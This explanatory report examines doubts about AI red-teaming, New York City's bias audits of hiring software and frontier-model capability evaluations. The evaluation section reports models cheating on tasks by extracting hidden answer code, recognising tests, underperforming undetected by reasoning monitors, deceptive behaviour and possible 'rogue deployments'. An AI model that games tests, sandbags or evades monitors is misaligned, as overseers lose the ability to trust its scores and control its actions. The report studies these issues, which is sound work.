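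These two come close to showing a gap between public reliance and private doubt, because the same person used a dataset and doubted it. They may have had a good reason to use it. Another participant explained that reusing a dataset allowed a fair comparison with previous work. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues read participants' published papers before the interviews but do not report whether those papers mention the repetition, so the doubt may already have been public.

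### What happens to the findings

Participants in the dataset study had almost no complaints about employers, which is unsurprising since most were students. The closest to one came from a PhD student whose lab lost access to OpenAI's models after the company flagged the lab's red-teaming research as a violation of its terms of use.

The people whom Singh and colleagues interviewed also described how companies handle the results of red-teaming. Contractors rarely learned what a company had done about the problems they reported. After one exercise, the developers told David that they might use the team's prompts to update their safety filters, but he never found out whether they did. Pearce feared that red-teaming could be "kind of a waste of time" because developers had no process for acting on the results. "Emily", who worked on AI safety in industry, said that companies decide what to report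 and that outsiders are lucky to get a report at all.

Confidentiality agreements could make this worse. Interviewees generally accepted that companies needed them to share unfinished models. But contractors often chose not to tell the company about a safety problem because they might want to write about it later, and feared that doing so would break the agreement if they had already reported it.

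A contractor who sees no change cannot tell whether the company ignored the finding or could not fix the problem. Zhì pointed out that a company cannot simply patch a language model and move on, as it can with other software. "Peter", an auditor, said that retraining a large model costs millions of dollars, so red-teaming would at most lead to smaller adjustments.

The timing of red-teaming adds to the difficulty. Most of the practitioners thought it worked best late in development, after other checks, and one explained that by then the team knows exactly what the product is for. In the Chinese interviews, late testing was a source of resistance. Both views make sense, because findings about a nearly finished product are the most relevant to its users but also take the most work to act on.

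### Microsoft's defence

In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Bullwinkel, Minnich and 24 colleagues, all from Microsoft, defend red-teaming under their own names. They describe the work of the company's AI red team, which had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products by October 2024. They acknowledge "a healthy dose of skepticism" about whether current red-teaming works.

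They argue that red-teamers can find problems that benchmarks miss. A benchmark covers harms its authors already knew about, while a red team can look for new ones. A red team can also adapt its tests to the product, which matters because the same model is riskier when it summarises patients' records than when it helps someone write a story. In one operation, the team found that a video-processing product contained an outdated component that could have given an attacker access to internal systems. Microsoft updated the component and isolated it from the network. A test of the AI model's answers would not have revealed this flaw.

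In their paper, Bullwinkel and colleagues also concede much of what red-teamers say in confidence, so doubts about the method are not much of a secret, at least in general form. They write that testers who get a harmful answer may not know what caused it or how likely it is to recur, and that people may disagree about whether it is harmful. Language models can judge simple matters, such as whether an answer contains hate speech, but they are less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine. The researchers also say that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete, and they ask how red teams could standardise their practices to communicate their methods and findings clearly.

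Bullwinkel and colleagues include none of the complaints about organisations, and they describe no dispute in which a product team resisted a finding or a manager narrowed a test. Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and product teams are responsible for fixing them, but the paper doesn't give a figure for how often they do. Only one of its five case studies, on the video product, includes the fix, although they also mention repeated rounds of testing and repair on Microsoft's Phi-3 models.

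People writing on behalf of their employer are unlikely to describe such conflicts, so their silence is poor evidence that there were none. Microsoft may still have fewer than most companies. The Chinese engineer whose firm aimed to be "second least" compliant thought, as an outsider, that Microsoft could emphasise security because it was already ahead, while companies trying to catch up cared mainly about avoiding mistakes and keeping their users.

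### The charge of "security theater"

Security theater is a measure that makes people feel safer without making them much safer. Feffer and colleagues apply the phrase to red-teaming. They object to offering it as the answer to every risk when public descriptions leave its meaning so vague, though they accept that companies may use it effectively in private. After also analysing public comments to NIST, the US standards agency, they concluded that public discussion of red-teaming does more to reassure regulators than to provide a solution.

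The interviews support the complaint about vagueness. Practitioners interviewed in 2023 disagreed about what red-teaming was, and participants in the 2026 study still disagreed. Twenty treated it as a search for as many failures as possible, and two as a way to detect inappropriate content. Emily's and David's experiences support the complaint about disclosure. Paras's comparison with an antigen test supports the central objection, because a company that cites red-teaming as proof of safety claims more than the method can show.

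The idea that red-teaming mainly serves to reassure regulators has less support. The keyword lists and the "second least" remark fit it well, but they come from a few people in one country. Singh and colleagues also write that practitioners worry about "security theater", but this should not count as a second, independent accusation. They take the phrase from Feffer and colleagues, and Pearce, the interviewee they quote alongside it, was complaining that developers do not act on what red teams find.

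The interviews do not support the stronger claim that the testing is only for show. The team that tested the weather software found a flaw so serious that the people in charge stopped the exercise, which they would have had no reason to do if the testing were only for show. For a buyer, a company's statement that it red-teamed its product is weak evidence of safety by itself. A list of what the team found and what the company fixed would be much stronger evidence, even if the team had missed a lot.

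## Do auditors trust the bias audits they sign?

Employers in New York City that use certain kinds of software to screen job applicants must get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary of the results. Researchers have interviewed people who carry out these audits, and several had doubts about the data behind the figures and the standard that clients use to judge those figures.

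### What New York's law requires

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 covers software that uses machine learning or similar methods to score, rank or sort job applicants or employees up for promotion. An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

The law applies only if the software "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer can therefore usually avoid the audit by giving the software's score and a recruiter's opinion equal weight.

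An independent auditor must be able to judge objectively and must have had no part in developing, selling or using the software. During the audit, the auditor also can't work for, or have a financial interest in, the employer or the vendor (the company that supplies the software). The city does not license auditors or keep a list of approved ones. Neither the law nor the rules specify who pays them. In practice auditors work for clients, who may be employers or vendors. The fee presumably doesn't count as a financial interest, or no client could hire an auditor. (A trial that changed who pays auditors comes later.)

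The employer, not the auditor, must publish the summary. It must include the audit's date, an explanation of the data's source, the number of people whose sex or race is unknown, and a table of results for each group. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an FAQ from the agency that enforces the law, adds that auditors can explain the data or calculations further. But nobody has to state whether the figures are good evidence that the software is fair, so an auditor who thinks they are not can omit that opinion and still produce a complete, lawful audit.

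### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The main figure in the table is the *impact ratio*. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the software moves forward, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If the software advances 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.45/0.60, or 0.75. Auditors calculate the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. When the software gives scores, they replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants.

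People who know US employment law usually compare these ratios with 0.8. Under a rule of thumb called the *four-fifths rule*, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of discrimination. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) explain in *Auditing Work*, a study of how auditors apply the New York law, that a ratio below 0.8 may attract regulators' attention and often needs a justification. A higher ratio usually creates a presumption that the process is fair, but the employer can still lose a discrimination case.

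Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. *§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, in the Rules of the City of New York, describes an invented audit in which Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33, because only three of 12 scored above the median. The employer in the example could publish this result and keep using the software. But other laws against discrimination would still apply, so publishing a low ratio could help someone sue.

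### How pooled data can hide a problem

An audit can combine data from several employers that use the same software. One of them might treat group B much worse than group A, while another treats both groups equally.

| | Selected from group A | Selected from group B | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer 1 | 20 of 100 (20%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 0.50 |
| Employer 2 | 40 of 100 (40%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 1.00 |
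| Both together | 60 of 200 (30%) | 42 of 120 (35%) | 0.86 |

In the combined data, the lowest ratio is group A's 0.86, which is above 0.8. Group B now seems to do better because most of its members applied to employer 2, which selects a much larger share of applicants from every group.

Employer 1 could lawfully rely on the combined figure. Under New York City's rules, an employer that already uses the software may rely on a pooled audit if it has given its own data to the auditor. An employer that has never used the software may rely entirely on other employers' data. In one example from the rules, an employer with three years of its own data, enough for a statistically significant audit, may still choose a pooled audit. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection adds that the employers need not have used the software to fill the same type of job.

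It is reasonable to allow pooling because more data makes the ratio less subject to chance. Employer 1 had only 20 applicants from group B. Even if the software gave every applicant a 20% chance of selection, it would select two or fewer of those 20 about 21% of the time, so a ratio of 0.5 could easily be bad luck. But an auditor who receives both employers' data can see the 0.5, and the rules do not require the auditor to report it. The summary has to explain the source of the data, so a careful reader might learn that the auditor pooled it, but could not work out employer 1's own ratio.

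### Who the interviewees were

Auditors had complained about their working conditions before the New York law took effect. In 2022, Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini published a field scan of algorithm auditors, based on 152 anonymous survey responses and ten interviews. Groves and colleagues cite it among several earlier works that identified obstacles such as poor access to data, unclear metrics and a lack of common standards. They found the same obstacles in New York. The field scan covered algorithm auditing in general, so it doesn't show how many New York auditors trust their own reports.

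Groves and colleagues conducted their interviews between July 2023 and January 2024. The final version of their paper, *Auditing Work*, lists 17 interviewees, with each person's background and type of organisation. An earlier version, from February 2024, gives 16 but covers interviews only up to December 2023. *Code & conduct* (Groves 2024), a companion report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, gives 15 interviews with 17 people in its summary but 17 interviews with 15 people in its methods section. The correct number of people is almost certainly 17. Three organisations supplied two people each, so a couple of joint interviews would explain why there were fewer interviews than interviewees.

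Eleven of the 17 interviewees provided audits. The others included people who prepared companies for an audit, someone who certified audits, and a developer of hiring software. Groves and colleagues identify speakers only by number, but the companion report thanks 14 participants by name. Auditing hiring software is a small field, and colleagues might recognise each other's opinions, so some interviewees may have been more guarded than in an anonymous survey.

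### What they doubted

Nine interviewees, including five audit providers, called the four-fifths rule a flawed target that they had to address to satisfy clients. This is fairly strong evidence that auditors use a standard they doubt. They may still trust their reports, because an auditor can publish accurate impact ratios without calling 0.8 a pass. The other six audit providers may not have trusted the rule either, since Groves and colleagues list only the people who raised the problem.

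One auditor objected to how the New York rules set the comparison group. Analysts traditionally decide which group they want to protect before they see the data, but under these rules, whichever group has the highest rate becomes the standard for the others. The auditor said this threw the test's statistical validity "out the window" and let people pick data to make software look unbiased. The method can also make fair software look biased. With 14 combinations of sex and race, some with very few people, one group may have the highest rate by luck alone, which lowers every other group's ratio.

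The same auditor also said that the city gave almost no guidance on sampling, so a dishonest auditor could easily choose rows of a client's data that gave "stellar results". This auditor and others said they would never do this. So they doubted what a signature on a bias audit guarantees in general, but did not extend that doubt to their own work.

Clients and vendors controlled the data, and some were reluctant to share it. One auditor had to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor to get what the audit needed. Another said that some clients were "frugal" with their data until early results suggested a problem, and then gave full access. A client whose early results look good has no similar reason to share more.

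Many employers did not know the sex or race of their applicants. Some auditors reported guessing from applicants' names. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection does not allow audits to use inferred data, but the auditors may have done this before the department said so in late June 2023. One client assumed that half of its applicants were women because women make up about half of the US population. If a company assumes this about both its applicants and the people it selected, the impact ratio will always be exactly 1, whatever the software did. With 1,000 applicants and 300 selections, for example, the company would record 150 selections out of 500 applicants for each sex.

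These doubts undermine the published figures more than any others raised in the interviews. Readers cannot correct figures that rest on guesses about who applied, whereas they can apply a stricter rule to the published table if they think the four-fifths rule is too lenient.

Interviewees disagreed about independence. Two thought being paid for audits could compromise it. Two pointed out that US law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, while several of the New York firms sold advice on AI alongside bias audits. Many interviewees had audited companies they already had a relationship with. Some employers had used another of their own departments as the "independent" auditor.

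But others wanted a closer relationship with clients. One said that a better audit required helping clients manage their data better. Two people from a company that prepared clients for audits thought an auditor should give no advice at all, so they refused to call themselves auditors. They also found preparation and advice more lucrative than audits.

Most of the auditors liked the law's aims but did not think it worked particularly well. One compared it to the first pancake, which always turns out badly but has to come before the others. Several thought a standard metric was important, and one said the audits had made clients think about responsible AI.

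Groves and colleagues collected published audits as background but did not match them with what the auditors said in interviews, so the interviews do not establish that any particular auditor signed a report while hiding a doubt about it. The law does not ask for the auditor's opinion, so a report could easily omit a doubt about the four-fifths rule or the comparison group, though some auditors may have included one voluntarily. The published audits range from bare tables to much longer assessments.

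### An audit firm's public criticism

Eticas, a firm that audits AI systems, has criticised the New York audits under its own name. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Eticas's founder and chief executive, Galdon Clavell, and its lead data scientist, González Sendino, describe what the firm learned from building software to help employers comply with Local Law 144.

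They call the impact ratio "both limited and misleading" as a test of fairness. Equal selection rates do not show that software judges individuals accurately. Software could select the same share of two groups while rejecting the best candidates from one and the worst from the other. The ratio also covers only one step in hiring. A manager can reintroduce bias at the interview, and an audit of the software will not detect it.

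The two also object that employers can use data from anywhere and any period. The racial make-up of applicants in some published audits made them suspect that the data did not come from New York. The city requires auditors to use records of real applicants if there are enough, and to explain any limits on the data, but it does not require the applicants to be local or recent.

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino's most specific complaint is about small groups. An auditor may leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. They argue that this lets auditors exclude some of the people most vulnerable to bias, such as Native Americans and Pacific Islanders, and they want the city to abolish the exception.

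The Rules of the City of New York include a hypothetical audit of 2,571 applicants, divided into 14 groups by sex and race. Only Native American women have an impact ratio below 0.8, at 0.789. Because there are only 17 of them, or 0.7% of the total, the exception for small groups would let an auditor leave out the only ratio that fails the four-fifths rule.

The summary would still have to give the number of Native American women, their selection rate and the reason for excluding them, so a reader could work out the ratio. The auditor would also have a defensible reason for the exclusion, because the software selected seven of the 17 women, and one more selection would have raised the ratio to about 0.90. Abolishing the exception for very small groups would make the tables more complete, but those groups' ratios would still be mostly noise.

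Galdon Clavell and González Sendino go too far when they write that the law relies on the four-fifths rule (which they call the 80/20 rule) to judge acceptable performance, since neither the law nor the city's rules mention it. They also have a commercial interest in the argument. Eticas sells a broader audit that measures many of the things they say the New York version misses, and they describe their Local Law 144 product as a "lite" version of it. However, anyone can independently check their points about the 2% exception and the impact ratio.

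Job applicants are much more likely to see an employer's audit summary than Eticas's paper, so the paper's criticism helps them only if the summary includes it.

### What employers have published

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for every bias audit that employers, vendors and auditors published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although over 98% of them use software to manage job applications. The law may not cover much of that software, so the gap is not a measure of how many companies broke it.

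Gerchick and colleagues conclude that the audits don't adequately evaluate bias. Many of their reasons match what auditors said in interviews, including missing data on sex and race and unclear pooling of data. They also criticise metrics that don't reflect how employers use the software. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take an automated test, and half of each group score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, but if the ten best scores all belong to men and the employer interviews only the top ten, no woman gets an interview.

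They also found that missing data could often change whether a tool satisfied the four-fifths rule. For example, the city's invented audit of 2,571 applicants gives Black applicants an impact ratio of 0.84 but leaves out 250 people of unknown sex or race. If 22 of them were Black applicants whom the software had rejected, and the selection rate for white applicants stayed the same, the ratio would fall just below 0.8.

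Gerchick and colleagues describe an earlier search by other researchers that found 13 separate reports containing 386 impact ratios, 96% of them above 0.8. That share may be high partly because employers with the worst results did not publish them. Some auditors told Groves and her colleagues that they had completed audits that clients then chose not to publish. An interviewee who had worked for a vendor said that "everybody is scared" of publishing a ratio below 0.8 because it could be grounds for a lawsuit.

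These auditors know about unpublished results that readers can't see. If 20 employers commission audits and the five with the lowest ratios keep them private, the other 15 reports can all be accurate and still give a false impression of hiring software in general. Published audits can also disappear. Gerchick and colleagues noticed that employers or auditors often replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which made it hard for readers to see whether the results had changed.

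### Weak enforcement

An employer who breaks the law faces a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Some interviewees doubted that the city would catch many offenders. The person who had worked for a vendor called enforcement "not fantastic" and blamed the city government's wish to be friendly to business.

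Two years later, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reached a similar conclusion about the results. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's guide for its clients, summarises the Comptroller's December 2025 audit of the city department responsible for the law. The audit, which covered July 2023 to June 2025, found enforcement "ineffective". When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline about hiring software as a test, 75% of the calls were misrouted and never reached the department.

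The department had also checked the bias audits that 32 companies posted, and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases, though they did not establish that each one broke the law. According to DLA Piper, the department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the software.

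The Comptroller's findings suggest that, at least until mid-2025, an employer who gave an auditor poor data had little reason to expect the city to notice. The findings concern enforcement, however, and are not evidence of what auditors believe.

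## What do evaluators of frontier AI models say about their own tests?

New York City prescribes what goes into a bias audit, but the companies that build the most capable AI models mostly choose their own tests for dangerous abilities, set their own thresholds and write their own reports. This leaves them room to include their doubts. In 2025 and 2026, some of these companies and several outside organisations that test their models wrote at length about their doubts about the tests.

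### From a threat to a release decision

A dangerous-capability evaluation starts with a threat, such as someone using a model to recreate a deadly virus. Evaluators can't safely let anyone attempt that, so they choose a safer *proxy task* that needs some of the same abilities. They score the model on the task and compare the score with a threshold. Then someone has to judge what the result means for the model's release.

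Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, describes a trial in which people with PhD-level expertise used the model to write step-by-step instructions for reconstructing a difficult virus. Assessors counted the critical failures in each set of instructions, up to a maximum of 18. The average with Opus 4.6 was 6.6, and Anthropic would have stopped treating the trial as reassuring if it had fallen below 1.8.

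Anthropic had previously treated an average below 4.5 critical failures as an important warning sign. After consulting experts, it lowered the threshold to 1.8, which makes the warning harder to trigger. The change didn't affect the outcome, because the average of 6.6 was above both thresholds. People using the previous model, Opus 4.5, averaged only 5.6 critical failures, but they had four days rather than three, so the results can't be used to compare how much the two models help. Anthropic published all of this with the result.

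At Anthropic, specialist teams run the tests and write a report, another internal team criticises it, and the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" make the decision. A tester who thinks a proxy task is poor could be overruled at any stage, and the published scores would still be correct.

### Why failing a task does not rule out an ability

Completing a task without cheating shows that a model can do it, but a failure could mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the evaluators did a poor job of *elicitation*, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can.

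Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, report that OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo could exploit only 5% of the examples of a common software flaw on one benchmark. Another team gave the model a better *scaffold*, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work. The model then exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt, and all of them when it could try repeatedly. A company with a threshold of 50% would have cleared the model on the original score but not on the new one.

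Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, conclude that tests can establish a minimum for what a model can do but not a maximum. A company needs to know the maximum to argue that the model is safe.

Barnett and Thiergart's argument is weaker when applied to misuse by people than to a model acting on its own. To rule out misuse, evaluators only have to get more out of the model than an attacker could, and they have advantages, such as access to a version without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle but doubt that current evaluators manage it, and they think it would be especially hard if the attacker were a state. A model pursuing its own goals, however, might use abilities that no evaluator had found.

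Anthropic had the same difficulty with Opus 4.6. In one test, the model had to speed up low-level machine-learning code. Its best speedup was 190-fold with the standard scaffold and 427-fold with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need about eight hours to reach 200-fold and 40 hours to reach 300-fold, so changing the scaffold took the model from just below the eight-hour level to above the 40-hour level. The company reported both figures and wrote that its current tools might be holding the model back.

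Faulty tests can also make a model look weaker than it is. Anthropic used 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified as a check on programming ability, and Opus 4.6 solved 21.24 of them on average, just short of the threshold of 22.5. Later that month OpenAI announced that many of the benchmark's hardest tasks were unfair. If ten of the 45 were impossible as written, the model solved 61% of the rest. (Little depended on this score, because Anthropic had already adopted the security measures that crossing the threshold would require.)

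### When the tests are too easy

A test is *saturated* when models score so highly that evaluators can no longer learn much from it. Opus 4.6 solved nearly every task in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, with 30 attempts at each. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer track progress in hacking with its existing benchmarks. Anthropic's most demanding automated biology tests were also largely saturated, so it relied on trials with human participants and on experts who probed the model.

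The most awkward decision was whether Opus 4.6 had reached the AI research threshold in Anthropic's policy, which is the ability to do the whole job of a junior researcher who works remotely for the company. The model passed most of the automated tests meant to rule this out, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether better scaffolding and tools would probably let the model replace such a researcher within three months. In its summary, Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed this.

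The full results appear later in the same card and are more mixed. Eleven people said that replacement was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted the last five to clarify their views and reported that all of them either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or were more pessimistic on reflection.

Anthropic had good reason to follow up with the five, because several had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with a yes, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. But it mentions no similar check on the 11 who gave the reassuring answer, and rechecking only the yes answers could lower their number but not raise it. The five were also explaining themselves to an employer that would face extra obligations if they were right, though they may just have misread the question.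 Either way, someone who read only the summary would think the staff had agreed from the start.

Anthropic had not decided in advance how many yes answers would put a model over the threshold. It expected such a model to get "many" across most areas of the company's work, so five might not have changed the decision. It also called the case for ruling out the ability "more tenuous than for any previous model", and chose to publish a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as crossing the threshold would have required.

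In its April 2026 system card for a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described reports from internal users as "inherently subjective, and not necessarily reliable". It also disclosed that, late in testing, it had found oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's abilities.

### Three estimates for one model

METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI models work on their own, measures a model's *time horizon*. This is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. In a February progress report, METR (2026) wrote that even its newly expanded set of tasks was nearly saturated.

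When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR's estimate for the model depended heavily on how it counted such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
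| Count it as failure (the usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

None of these methods for scoring attempts in which a model cheated is satisfactory. Counting them as failures could understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to solve the task honestly, while counting them as successes could overstate it. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

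METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI. METR says all of this in the summary of its report, beside the numbers. It was similarly open about uncertainty in its 2025 report on an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, where it gave an estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

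### When a model recognises a test

Some tests measure how a model chooses to behave, such as whether it would sabotage its developer's research. A good result means little if the model behaved well because it recognised the test.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, spent three working days testing an early version of Opus 4.6 and found no sabotage of safety research. Anthropic published both the findings and the institute's doubts in the system card. The institute warned that the model might sabotage research extremely rarely, or wait until it was confident that nobody would catch it, and that it might behave differently in a test than in a real job.

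In 2.3% of its interactions with the institute, Opus 4.6 mentioned that it was being evaluated, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But when the institute asked it which of two conversations was a test, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5 and 50% for guessing. So evaluators can't assume that Opus 4.6 hasn't recognized a test just because it doesn't mention it.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, got access to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before its release. Preliminary testing found no egregious misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intends), but the model's outputs often included statements that it was being tested. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because it thought it could learn little more without substantial, lengthy further experiments. In a summary that Apollo helped to write, Anthropic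 told readers not to treat the testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

Anthropic printed the reason for Apollo's refusal in the card, though it could have left Apollo out. It also released the model without Apollo's assessment.

The institute rarely saw Opus 4.6 mention tests, while Apollo saw it often. They used different scenarios, so both observations could be accurate.

OpenAI included Apollo Research's findings on GPT-5 in the model's 2025 system card. Apollo later revised some of them in a post on its own website, *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*. It slightly lowered the overall rate of deceptive behaviour, to 2.46%, after adopting a stricter definition in one scenario. It also withdrew its view that a certain correlation was clear evidence that GPT-5 behaved honestly because it recognised tests. The original system card does not include these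 revisions.

A model that recognises a test might also do badly on purpose to hide an ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model, when told to do this, could underperform without being detected by systems that read its written reasoning. OpenAI stressed that the model was following instructions and that it broke safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. But the result weakens any safety argument based on a low score, since the same monitors might miss a model that underperformed without being told to.

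OpenAI published that card on 3 September 2026. Six days later it expanded the discussion of limitations, adding next to the results that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and concealment, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. If a future model showed far fewer signs of bad behaviour, METR says it might worry that the model had learned to evade detection. METR adds that outsiders could not find out whether it had by running ordinary tests before release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

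### What outside evaluators can publish

METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol begins with a warning about its independence. METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. METR says this did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR advises readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

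Outside evaluators also depend on what developers tell them. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that its GPT-5 results were not misleading.

METR had more freedom with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which it worked on a few months before it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models for the report but had no right to approve the final text. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without people's knowledge or permission, but could not make them very hard to stop.

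METR wrote in a footnote that any of the companies could have withdrawn without the public finding out, and that they could redact non-public information about themselves. METR also wrote that it depends on good working relationships with companies, and that it had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

Of all these signed statements, this one comes closest to revealing a private doubt. Readers know that METR left some criticism out, but not which company it concerned or how serious it was. The omissions may be trivial, since any careful author cuts claims that are hard to defend. But METR itself decided what was relevant, and it acknowledges that its relationships influenced some of its judgement calls. (Employment contracts can also restrict what a developer's own staff say, as a later section explains.)

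### Do the reports support the companies' claims?

Critics argued in 2025 that the evaluation reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly did not support the companies' claims that their models were safe. Their main complaint was that the companies published scores without explaining why those scores were reassuring. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, but OpenAI judged that its models were only close to being able to help novices create a known biological threat. It did not say what result would have changed that judgment. DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro without any human scores for comparison.

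The critics also saw signs of weak elicitation. On one set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.24 from one of its models, although METR had already got 0.51 from an older version. When DeepMind recalculated a model's score on its only AI research test to allow for several attempts, it rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72.

These examples show that readers could not check the companies' reasoning, but they do not show that the models were dangerous. OpenAI may have had good grounds for its conclusion about o3 and failed to publish them, but a buyer or regulator can assess only the published argument.

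The developers' best reply is that they don't have to prove a model lacks an ability if they protect against it anyway. Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. For Mythos Preview, it therefore used filters to block dangerous exchanges and controlled who could get an exemption. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "Critical" level of hacking ability, and strengthened its safeguards before releasing the model.

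This answers the criticism only for the dangers that the safeguards cover. Anthropic still had to rely on tests and expert judgement when it ruled out the possibility that Mythos Preview could significantly help to create new weapons far more destructive than known ones. Safeguards also need tests, and those can saturate too. In one set of tests, Astra resisted 99.99% of attempts to make it put a user's orders above its developer's, a result that OpenAI itself described as saturated.

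The 2026 reports also meet some of the critics' demands. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic gave thresholds for many of its tests, explained which evidence it based its decisions on, and identified tests it no longer considered useful.

Anthropic's disclosures are evidence against the idea that companies simply conceal their evaluators' doubts. The company itself published the saturated tests, the five awkward survey answers and Apollo's refusal. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, it also raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", attributing the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

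However, published doubts can be hard to find. Apollo's refusal is on page 119 of the Opus 4.6 card, which is over 200 pages long. The card's one-page abstract describes the model as well aligned and mentions neither the refusal nor the saturated tests. Because the cards give an organisation's agreed position, they also cannot show how many of its evaluators had stronger doubts, which a confidential survey could.

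### A laboratory check on the biology tests

Biology tests can understate how dangerous a model is if evaluators fail to draw out its full abilities. Written tests may also overstate the danger, because they leave out the manual skill that laboratory work requires. Anthropic acknowledged in the Opus 4.6 card that it did not know how much this skill matters compared with theoretical knowledge.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. During the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions each in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with some safety filters turned off. Participants received safety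 training but no instruction in laboratory techniques, so they had to work out for themselves how to do five tasks modelled on the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference was not statistically significant. The AI group also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

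The advantage was much larger in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of biology tasks done on a computer. Novices with AI got over 17% of answers right, more than three times the roughly 5% for those without it. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical laboratory task only about 1.4 times as likely. The difference supports the people who doubted that computer-based tests could predict what a novice would achieve in a laboratory, though it doesn't precisely measure how much such tests exaggerate, because the studies used different tasks and participants.

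AI may still have helped people in the trial. So few of them finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The estimate of 1.4 has a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have hindered people slightly or more than doubled their success, though a much larger benefit is unlikely.

Expert judgement was no more reliable. Before the results came in, biology experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% would with it. They overestimated both the novices' ability and how much AI would help them. This should concern developers, who now rely more on expert opinion because their automated tests are saturated.

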